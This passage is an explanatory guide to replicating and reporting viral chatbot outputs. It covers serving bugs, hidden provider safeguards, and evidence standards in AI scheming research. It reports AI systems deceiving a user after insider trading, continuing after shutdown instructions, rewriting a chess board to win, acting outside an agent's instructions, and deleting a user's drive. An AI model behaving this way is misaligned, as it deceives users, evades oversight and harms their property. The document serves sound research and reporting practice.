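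Publicity can also make a replication succeed. If someone reruns a viral prompt in an app with web search, the model may give the famous reply because the search returned coverage of it, as happened when Grok looked up its own surname. Turning search off prevents this, and reading the pages that the app fetched can reveal it. A newer model may also have been trained on the story, which is harder to rule out.

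Evidence of a goal has to show a pattern. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a tennis player who calls an opponent's serve out when it was in. One bad call could be a mistake, but if the player makes many and nearly all go against the opponent, cheating becomes a much better explanation.

A researcher could run a similar test on a coding agent that claims to have finished work it hasn't done, by counting how often it also reports finished work as unfinished. If it makes both errors about equally often, it is probably just bad at keeping track. If nearly all its errors make it look successful, the cause is more systematic, but it could still be training that rewarded claims of success, without any plan to deceive.

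More repetitions can't show that a chatbot has a feeling. If a model writes that it fears deletion in all 1,000 attempts, the researcher has shown that this output is very stable. A model that learned from human writing could produce it with or without any fear. Evidence of a feeling would have to come from something other than the words, and researchers don't agree on what would count.

### Explanations for a failed replication

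A failure has at least seven possible explanations, and each calls for different evidence:

| Explanation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Forgery | Signs of editing, an admission, or a search of the provider's records that finds no such reply |
| Missing context | The behaviour returns when the researcher restores a setting, a file or an earlier message |
| Too few attempts | The behaviour appears in a longer run under the same conditions |
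| Silent fix | The viral prompt stops working for everyone at about the same time, while unrelated answers stay the same |
| New model version | The old dated version still produces the behaviour through the API, and the new one doesn't |
| Routing to another model | A notice in the app, a different model name in the API's response, or different results from different accounts at the same hour |
| Temporary serving fault | Many unrelated prompts went wrong on the same dates, and the provider's incident log covers them |

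Some of these tests are possible only until the provider retires the model. After that, a failure to reproduce the behaviour on the replacement model is evidence only about the replacement.

My AI's other viral failure was harder to explain than the location denials. Users posted screenshots of it spelling out a racist slur as an acronym. Reporters at Motherboard, Vice's technology section, then asked it for acronyms of words and phrases that would break Snapchat's rules, and My AI replied that it had a "technical error". Snapchat didn't answer when the reporters asked whether it had changed the bot since the screenshots spread.

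The error could have come from a new filter or from an ordinary breakdown. Asking for a harmless acronym a minute later would have helped distinguish the two, because a filter would probably have let it through and a breakdown probably wouldn't have. Snapchat told the reporters that 99.5% of My AI's responses conformed to its guidelines. By that figure, 5,000 responses in every million didn't conform, which makes the screenshots easier to believe.

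### Serving faults at Anthropic

Providers run a popular model on many computers, and some can be faulty while others work normally. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run the model.

From 5 August, one bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer conversations. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. If every misrouted request had got a visibly bad answer, twenty separate requests would have had a 97% chance of producing at least one in the worst hour, but only a 15% chance in early August.

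That calculation assumes that the requests were independent, and they often weren't. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so someone who sent 20 messages in one conversation could get 20 bad answers while a colleague who did the same got none. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong servers during this period. The rest had none and could easily have dismissed the complaints.

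Testing through Google, which also sells access to Claude, would have been even more misleading, because the routing error affected fewer than one in 250,000 requests there (0.0004%).

Another bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, so a user who wrote in English could get Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer. A screenshot of this would look like a clumsy fake or, to some readers, a secret message. The bug affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for about four days and Sonnet 4 for about nine, and only on Anthropic's own service. The date and model of a screenshot are therefore a good way to check whether this bug could have caused the output.

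Anthropic also found a bug in the software that picks out the most likely tokens, which sometimes dropped the most likely one. Whether the bug appeared depended on the number of requests in a batch, and even on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The company confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 and couldn't reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the code from Sonnet 4 anyway. That was sensible, because failing to reproduce such an erratic bug is only weak evidence that it isn't there.

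A provider's incident log can help identify a serving fault, but it may be late or incomplete. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the log for these bugs, did not list Claude Opus 3 among the affected models until 12 September, more than two weeks after the faulty code went live. Someone who checked an odd Opus 3 reply against the log on 11 September would have ruled out a fault too soon. A fault can also end before anyone tests for it. Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) mentions an earlier one that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for only 56.5 hours.

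### When the provider can't reproduce it either

In spring 2026 users complained again, this time mainly about Claude Code, and at first Anthropic couldn't reproduce the problems in its own use or tests. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three changes the company had made to its products. The changes didn't affect the API, so anyone who used it to check the complaints would have found nothing wrong.

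| Change | Dates in 2026 | Who could have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March to 7 April | Anyone who had chosen a higher setting |
| The product deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Anyone whose session had never been idle for an hour |
| A new line in the system prompt limited the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Anyone whose tests were too narrow |

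The deletion began only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, and it made Claude forgetful and repetitive. A careful tester who opened a fresh session and worked straight through would never have seen it. For Anthropic's staff, an unrelated change to how the product displayed reasoning also stopped the bug from appearing in most command-line sessions.

Several weeks of testing had shown no harm from the length limit either. Anthropic found the harm only when it removed lines from the prompt and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. The users were right, and the company had failed to reproduce their complaints mostly because of how it tested.

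### Limits that users couldn't see

A provider can also deliberately weaken a model's answers without telling the user. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards for several risky subjects. If a request about cybersecurity or biology triggered a safeguard, the user saw a notice and got an answer from a less powerful model. For requests about building the most advanced language models, Fable 5 would give a weaker answer with no notice. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, in which Anthropic wrote that the safeguards for these requests "will not be visible to the user".

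According to another extract from the card, in thezvi's post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic could alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal activity, or apply a small amount of extra training. It expected these methods to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

This could have badly confused a replication. Suppose an engineer asked for help with a system for training large models and got an oddly poor answer. A colleague who reduced the request to a neutral programming question might get a good answer from the same model and not learn why the first was poor. An ablation would correctly identify the mention of training as the trigger. But the engineer might conclude that Fable 5 was bad at the subject or had decided to sabotage the work, when the cause was a rule Anthropic had added. Tests on ordinary requests would rarely reveal such a rule.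 At 0.03% of traffic, a random sample of 100 requests would have about a 3% chance of including one that triggered it.

Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the hidden restriction "appalling". The next day Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguards visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation for hiding them originally. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for weaknesses, while an invisible one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests.

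Under the revised policy, flagged requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 with a notice each time, and the API returns a reason. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised that month, lists the subjects that Fable 5's new safeguards screen for: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). An odd reply about computer security that appears to come from Fable 5 may therefore have come from Opus 4.8, and cropping a screenshot can easily remove the notice. Anyone who reruns such a question should record which model answered each time.

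The episode is also a reason for caution about general assurances. In its April post about Claude Code, Anthropic wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models." Less than seven weeks later, it released a model that it had intentionally made less useful for one kind of work. Anthropic did disclose this limit, in one paragraph of a 319-page document. The April statement may have been true when Anthropic wrote it, but it couldn't rule out a deliberate limit in a later model.

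### What hundreds of reports about bedtime establish

In the spring of 2026, people also complained that Claude kept telling them to go to sleep. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, found that hundreds of people had described this on Reddit. One user got the message three times in one night. Another often got it at about 8:30 a.m., with a promise to pick things up again in the morning.

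Sam McAllister of Anthropic called the habit a "bit of a character tic" and hoped to fix it in future models. Newswav's *Anthropic explains Claude's 'go to bed' messages as quirky AI trait* adds that the company doesn't regard it as a built-in feature. Neither statement identifies a cause, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a fuller explanation since.

The reports, together with McAllister's reply, leave little doubt that the behaviour was real. An article reposted on longform.social dates the behaviour to at least March and reports it in models from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.7. If that is right, it wasn't a fault in a single model. The article's writer had never received the message, but that is weak evidence because one person sees very few of Claude's conversations.

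Hundreds of reports still don't give a rate, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many people got the message and didn't post about it. If there were 300 reports, 600 people got the message if half of them posted about it, but 30,000 got it if only one in 100 posted. The total number of users is also missing. The reports aren't fully independent either, because someone who has read about the habit is more likely to notice a stray "get some rest" and post it.

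The details in the reports are more useful for testing explanations. Some users thought Anthropic was looking after their wellbeing or saving computing power. Quiroz-Gutierrez considered both unlikely, arguing in part that Claude has no information about how much a person uses it. But Claude's context includes the current conversation, which is some evidence of usage.

Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, suggested that Claude was repeating phrases from its training text. Leo Derikiants, who runs an AI research lab, suggested a hidden instruction or a reaction to a nearly full context window. The messages at 8:30 in the morning are evidence that Claude wasn't responding to the actual time, but they are compatible with the other suggestions.

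A controlled test wouldn't be difficult. A researcher could take one long conversation, vary its length and any mention of the time, and run each version through the API with no system prompt. If Claude told the user to sleep, the app's instructions would not be necessary for the behaviour. If it did so only in long conversations, including ones padded with neutral text, Derikiants's suggestion about a full context would be more plausible. Anthropic could also count how often the phrase appears in its own traffic, as OpenAI did with "goblin".

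A single full conversation can be more useful than all these reports for working out what prompted a reply. When Gemini told a student to die, readers could at least see what he had typed beforehand, even though nobody has explained the reply.

### Are anecdotes good evidence?

Researchers disagree about anecdotes most sharply in the study of AI scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers or users don't want. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues argue that this field relies too heavily on striking examples, as research on ape language did.

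One of those examples was Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan she signed "water bird", which people took as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. But she may have signed "water" and then "bird" because both were in front of her. Her observers wrote down the impressive combinations without working out how many would turn up by chance. With 132 signs there are 17,424 possible pairs, so a chimpanzee who signs all day is bound to produce some that seem clever. When Herb Terrace counted what his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed, he found nothing like the structure of human language, and Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was mostly a jumble of requests for an orange.

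Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in AI research. As far as they could tell in 2025, none of the main scheming studies they reviewed had gone through formal peer review. They also want better control conditions. In some tests, researchers give a model a task, tell it to shut down partway through, and report that it sometimes carries on. A control test could tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If the model wavered as often over dessert, the shutdown result would be better evidence of trouble with conflicting instructions than of a wish to survive.

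Counting how often a behaviour occurs doesn't help if the behaviour is defined too loosely. In a study of models playing chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. Summerfield and colleagues accept that this is hacking. But the researchers who ran the study also counted unexpected moves as hacking, and these may just be bad moves.

Defenders of single examples often make a weaker claim than the one their critics attack. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had a model manage a stock portfolio, put it under pressure from its manager and gave it an insider tip. The model sometimes used the tip and then hid that it had. The researchers called the result an "existence proof" and, as Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge, didn't claim to know how likely the behaviour was in practice. Their inference is sound, because one verified case refutes the claim that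 no model would deceive its user without being told to. The case does need a complete context, because it wouldn't refute the claim if a hidden instruction had asked for the deception.

Another defence is that rare failures matter when millions of people use a product, but this depends on how rare they are. A screenshot can't show whether a failure happens once in a million conversations or once in a trillion, and at the lower rate it might never happen again. Summerfield and colleagues point out that without replication, nobody can tell a lasting tendency from a fluke. They also warn against accepting weaker evidence because the possible outcome is frightening.

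They are right about forecasts, but a developer can take an easy precaution without believing a failure is likely. Anthropic did this when it withdrew the suspect code from Sonnet 4. Anecdotes can also show a developer where to look. Anthropic thanked users who had posted "specific, reproducible examples online" for helping it find the Claude Code problems, which its own tests had initially missed.

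In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) accept several of the criticisms and collect anecdotes more systematically in response. They gathered about 3.4 million posts from X, filtered them with language models, and identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. They treat individual incidents as proof that a behaviour can occur in ordinary use. If the incidents are genuine, they are a good answer to the complaint that models misbehave only in contrived tests.

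The filtering is the weak point. A language model scored each report out of nine, and 516 of the 698 incidents got a five, the lowest score that counted. A five allows for partial evidence, minor misbehaviour or some doubts about credibility. On a sample of 52 posts, the model agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers had agreed with each other. But people can't reliably recognise a good fake, so this comparison tests the scoring without confirming that the incidents happened.

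The incident with the highest score, an eight, was the blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the agent acted outside its instructions. The evidence doesn't support that much confidence, because the agent's personality file included encouragement to push back and the operator's account is unverified.

The researchers also found that incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the initial filter rose only 1.7-fold. They acknowledge that the increase in incidents could reflect a change in how models behave, more use of agents, or more attention to good evidence. If people were using agents five times as much, the rate per task would have stayed about the same. The last month also came soon after the launch of Moltbook, when agents were getting a lot of attention.

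*We should start looking for scheming in the wild*, a LessWrong post, proposes monitoring ordinary use of AI models in ways that protect the privacy of customers and developers. A company that did this could estimate how often scheming occurs by dividing the number of incidents it found by the number of conversations it searched.

Selected examples are still common in the companies' own research. In a 2026 post on its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic presents transcripts of simulated situations, which its researchers chose by hand because the behaviour was harmful. Where it has similar cases, it includes them too. Comparing these can help show which details the behaviour depended on, but hand-picked cases can't show how often it occurs.

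Some of the harmful incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe may not be scheming. In one case, a user told Antigravity, Google's coding tool, to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on the drive, including years of photographs. The researchers write that the tool misinterpreted the instruction, which is the kind of ordinary explanation that Summerfield and colleagues want people to rule out first. The incident provides almost no evidence of a hidden goal, but it still justifies making the tool ask before it deletes a drive.

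## What should a report of an unusual output contain?

Nobody could check the claim that an extra space brought back Gemini's abusive replies, because the press report included neither the message nor the number of attempts. A record with ten items prevents most such problems.

| Item | Question it lets another person answer |
|---|---|
| Product and model name, with the dated version if known | Am I testing the same model? |
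| Date and time, with the time zone | Could a fault, a fix or an update explain a different result? |
| App or API | Which hidden instructions might the model have received? |
| Full conversation, in the exact words | What led up to the reply? |
| Custom instructions and memory state | Did a preference or an old chat affect the reply? |
| Files and search results | Did the model copy or obey text from somewhere else? |
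| Settings, such as temperature and reasoning level | Was a rare reply equally likely in both tests? |
| Number of attempts | How rare could the behaviour be? |
| All outcomes, including errors and refusals | Did somebody pick out the striking replies? |
| Scoring rule | Would I have counted the same replies? |

The report should give these details for both the original reply and the reruns, since they may differ. Most details of the original have to come from the user's account, through a share link or an export. Writing "unknown" for a missing detail is better than leaving a blank, because readers may take a blank next to "custom instructions" to mean there weren't any.

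The prompt's exact wording matters more than people expect. *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh et al., 2025) describes a radiology study in which a model assigned liver scans to a standard risk category, and its answers changed substantially when the researchers wrote "Determine" instead of "Calculate". The date is useful even when the app displays a model name, because, as the paper points out, an app advertising "gpt-4o" could have been running any of three dated versions.

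The scoring rule should also cover how the researcher combined repeated replies. Park and colleagues list several ways, including taking an average, taking a majority vote, and counting a question as a success if any attempt succeeded. Suppose a chatbot makes threats in 10% of its replies, and a researcher asks each of many questions five times. The average will be about 10%. For the same replies, the figure will be about 41% if the researcher counts every question that drew at least one threat, and about 0.9% if the researcher counts only questions where a majority of the five replies contained threats.

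### Checklists from medical research

At least 137 studies of chatbots' health advice came out within a year of ChatGPT's release, but fewer than 40% reported basic details such as the date, the number of chat sessions or the number of prompts. The CHART Collaborative (2025) responded with a checklist of 12 items and 39 subitems, published in *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*. More than 500 people rated the draft items, and a panel of 48, including four patients, settled the final list.

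Park and colleagues' checklist, MI-CLEAR-LLM, is narrower. It covers how researchers choose, set up and question a model when they test its accuracy in medicine. Neither checklist matches the minimum record exactly:

| Minimum record | CHART | MI-CLEAR-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Product and model | Name, version and date of release or last update | Name, version and developer |
| Date and time | Date, city and country | Date |
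| App or API | Yes | Yes, with the reason for the choice |
| Full conversation | All prompts and replies, and whether the prompts had separate sessions | Exact text of representative prompts, and all of them if feasible |
| Custom instructions and memory | No item | Yes, where they apply and the researcher knows them |
| Files and search results | No item | Type and format of the input, and any web search the researchers added |
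| Settings | No item for temperature | Temperature and similar settings |
| Number of attempts | Sample size and repeat queries | Yes |
| All outcomes | Every reply | Consistency across attempts |
| Scoring rule | What counts as a successful answer, and how evaluators judged it | How the researchers combined several replies |

CHART covers the publication of every reply better than MI-CLEAR-LLM does, but MI-CLEAR-LLM is better on the hidden parts of the context, which have explained several viral outputs. Neither includes the time of day. That rarely matters for a study of medical accuracy, but it can matter for an unusual output, because the share of Claude requests that went to the wrong servers in August 2025 varied from hour to hour.

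Both checklists are for tests in which evaluators can compare a reply with a correct answer. A confession or a threat can't be checked this way, so researchers have to judge it against their own definition of the behaviour, and readers need to see that definition word for word.

Park and colleagues also consider chat apps a poor choice for testing a model on separate medical questions, because hidden instructions and memory can affect the answers. This is good advice for measuring a model's medical knowledge, but for a viral output from an app, the hidden instructions are part of what the researcher wants to test. Researchers investigating a screenshot can take the same approach as *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a study of advice on vegetarian and vegan diets that compares each chatbot product as users receive it, "under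 its recorded interface configuration", and not just the model inside it.

Some researchers have begun to use CHART. The study of dietary advice and *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* both come with a completed checklist, and the latter limits its findings to the period when the researchers questioned the chatbots. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, a 2026 study of questions about vitamin D deficiency in children, cites CHART and warns that one chatbot name may refer to different models over time. These examples don't show how widely researchers follow the guideline.

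A completed checklist can also leave important gaps. *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, a filled-in copy from a published article, lists the study protocol as "N/A". Without a protocol, readers may be unable to check that the researchers chose their scoring rule before they read the replies.

### Forms for reporting flaws

A user who wants the company to fix a problem needs to send the company a report as well as publish one. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre of MIT and others, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that builds on that proposal. A user fills in one form, downloads the report, and can have the system send it to several AI developers, security agencies and incident databases at once.

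The researchers compared 12 existing forms, which had between 7 and 53 fields each. Most collected only the model's name, or left further details to an open text box. Developers told the researchers that to fix a problem they also needed the version, the user's location and how the user had reached the model (through a website, an API or another company's product). People who report flaws wanted short forms, so FLARE-AI has only six required fields: an identifier for the reporter (contact details are optional), the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact and a timestamp.

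Steps to reproduce the flaw, statistical results, evidence files and a session identifier are all optional. A report that a chatbot threatened the user could therefore be valid without including any messages from the conversation. A short form probably brings in more reports, which is sensible for a system meant to alert companies quickly, but the user should attach the minimum record as an evidence file.

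The sample report that Longpre and colleagues publish shows that a completed form can still leave a lot unclear. It lists the system as "OpenAI (ChatGPT, API, Playground)", which covers the app, the API and a testing page for developers. The version field contains GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the description mentions only the models ada and babbage. Prevalence is listed as "uncommon". For an unusual chatbot reply, "64 hits in 100 attempts" would be much more useful, because a company could repeat the test after a fix and compare the rates.

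Counts matter less for ordinary software bugs, because many of them appear every time someone follows the same steps. At a 2024 event at the hacker conference DEF CON, participants who found flaws in a language model had to prepare statistically valid reports, and an independent panel settled disputes. Statistical validity is a higher standard than any of FLARE-AI's required fields, and probably too high for a member of the public with one frightening reply.

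There is less evidence of uptake for FLARE-AI than for CHART. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and several organisations have committed to receiving reports. But MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes the website as a demo. Longpre and colleagues leave it to later research to measure whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

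### Removing private details from a transcript

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, families and employers, so a complete record may not be safe to publish. A user can normally remove names, addresses, account numbers and details about other people. Users should remove instructions to the model only as a last resort, because they often explain the output. Instructions were blacked out in the TaskRabbit transcript, for example, so outsiders could not tell how far the prompt explained GPT-4's lie.

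Every removal should leave a visible mark at the same place in the conversation. A label such as "PERSON A" works for a name, as long as it refers to the same person throughout. For a longer passage, the mark should give the length and subject, such as "REMOVED: 140 words about a relative's illness". Deleting a whole message without a mark is especially misleading, because it makes the next reply look like an answer to something else. Replacing the text is safer than drawing a black box over it, because some documents keep the words underneath.

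Removing private details changes the context, so the published version may not produce the behaviour at the same rate. The researcher can test this by replacing the details with invented ones of the same kind and running both versions. If the behaviour appears in 30 of 50 attempts with the original and 28 of 50 with the altered version, the private details probably weren't needed, and other people can work with the altered version. If it never appears with the altered version, the cause may be in the removed text.

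In that case, somebody independent should see the original, as they should if the user and the company disagree about what the conversation contained or if the report makes a serious accusation that depends on a removed passage. This could be a journalist, a university researcher or, for a security flaw, a coordination centre such as CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University. They should publish a short statement of what they confirmed, for example that the 140 removed words contain no instruction to the model and no mention of secrets.

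The researcher can also publish a cryptographic hash of the original file, a short code that software computes from the file and that changes if even one letter does. If a third party later receives the file and computes the same code, nobody has altered the file since the researcher published the hash. The file could still have been forged before then, so the third party should also compare it with the user's account.

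FLARE-AI is also designed to separate public and private evidence. Its software scans free text for personal information, and incident databases receive only the public part of a report, while developers receive the full technical details. If the user hasn't deleted the chat, a session identifier can help the developer find it in its own records without the user publishing any of it.

Sexual material involving children is an exception. Possessing a copy may be illegal, even as evidence and even if a model generated it, so a researcher shouldn't save it, attach it to a report or show it to a journalist. FLARE-AI has a question about such material in its first step and directs the reporter to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report.

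### A complete record for an invented case

In this invented case, a screenshot shows a fictional chatbot, ExampleChat, claiming that somebody had told it to hide something. The user's data export contains a role-play instruction that the screenshot doesn't show.

| Item | Original reply | Reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Product and model | ExampleChat, example-2-2026-08-20 according to the export | Same name in the export |
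| Date and time | 3 October 2026, 21:14, UK time | 5 October 2026, 10:00 to 13:40, UK time |
| App or API | Web app | Web app |
| Full conversation | User: "Is there anything you aren't telling me?" Reply: "Yes. They told me to hide something from you." | The same question in a new conversation each time |
| Custom instructions | "Play a night archivist with orders to hide one file. Stay in character." | A: none. B: the original text |
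| Memory | Off | Off |
| Files and search results | None, with search off | None, with search off |
| Settings | Standard reasoning, temperature unknown | Standard reasoning, temperature unknown |
| Number of attempts | One, with no other branches in the export | 100 of A and 100 of B, alternating |
| All outcomes | The reply above, which is not in the count | A: 0 hits, 91 replies that denied hiding anything, 9 general remarks about hidden instructions. B: 64 hits, 29 replies in character with no mention of orders, 7 out of character. No errors |
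| Scoring rule | Same as for the reruns | A hit is a reply claiming that somebody told the chatbot to hide something from the user. A general remark that chatbots can have hidden instructions is not a hit |
| Removed text | The user's email address, from the image only | None |

The researcher fixed the number of attempts and the scoring rule before starting. Two people separately scored the 200 replies in a random order, without labels showing which condition, A or B, each reply came from. They disagreed on three replies, and a third person decided those. The scorers could often guess the condition because an archivist's voice revealed it. The researcher therefore published all 200 replies for others to score.

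The scoring rule matters here because of the nine general remarks in condition A. A chatbot may well have a confidential system prompt, so a reply that mentions this possibility could be accurate. Counting those nine replies as hits would have raised the rate without the role-play from 0% to 9%.

With no hits in 100 attempts, the 95% upper bound for the question alone is about 3%. With the role-play instruction, the rate is 64%, and the 95% interval runs from about 54% to 73%. Even if the true rate without the instruction were 3%, only about three of the 64 hits would be likely to appear without it. The test can't show what ExampleChat's system prompt contained, since the researcher never saw it, or how the chatbot responds to other questions. The results justify this claim:

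On 5 October 2026, ExampleChat's web app was asked the question in the screenshot in 200 new conversations. In 64 of the 100 conversations with the user's role-play instruction, it claimed that somebody had told it to hide something (95% interval about 54% to 73%). It made that claim in none of the 100 conversations without the instruction (95% upper bound about 3%).
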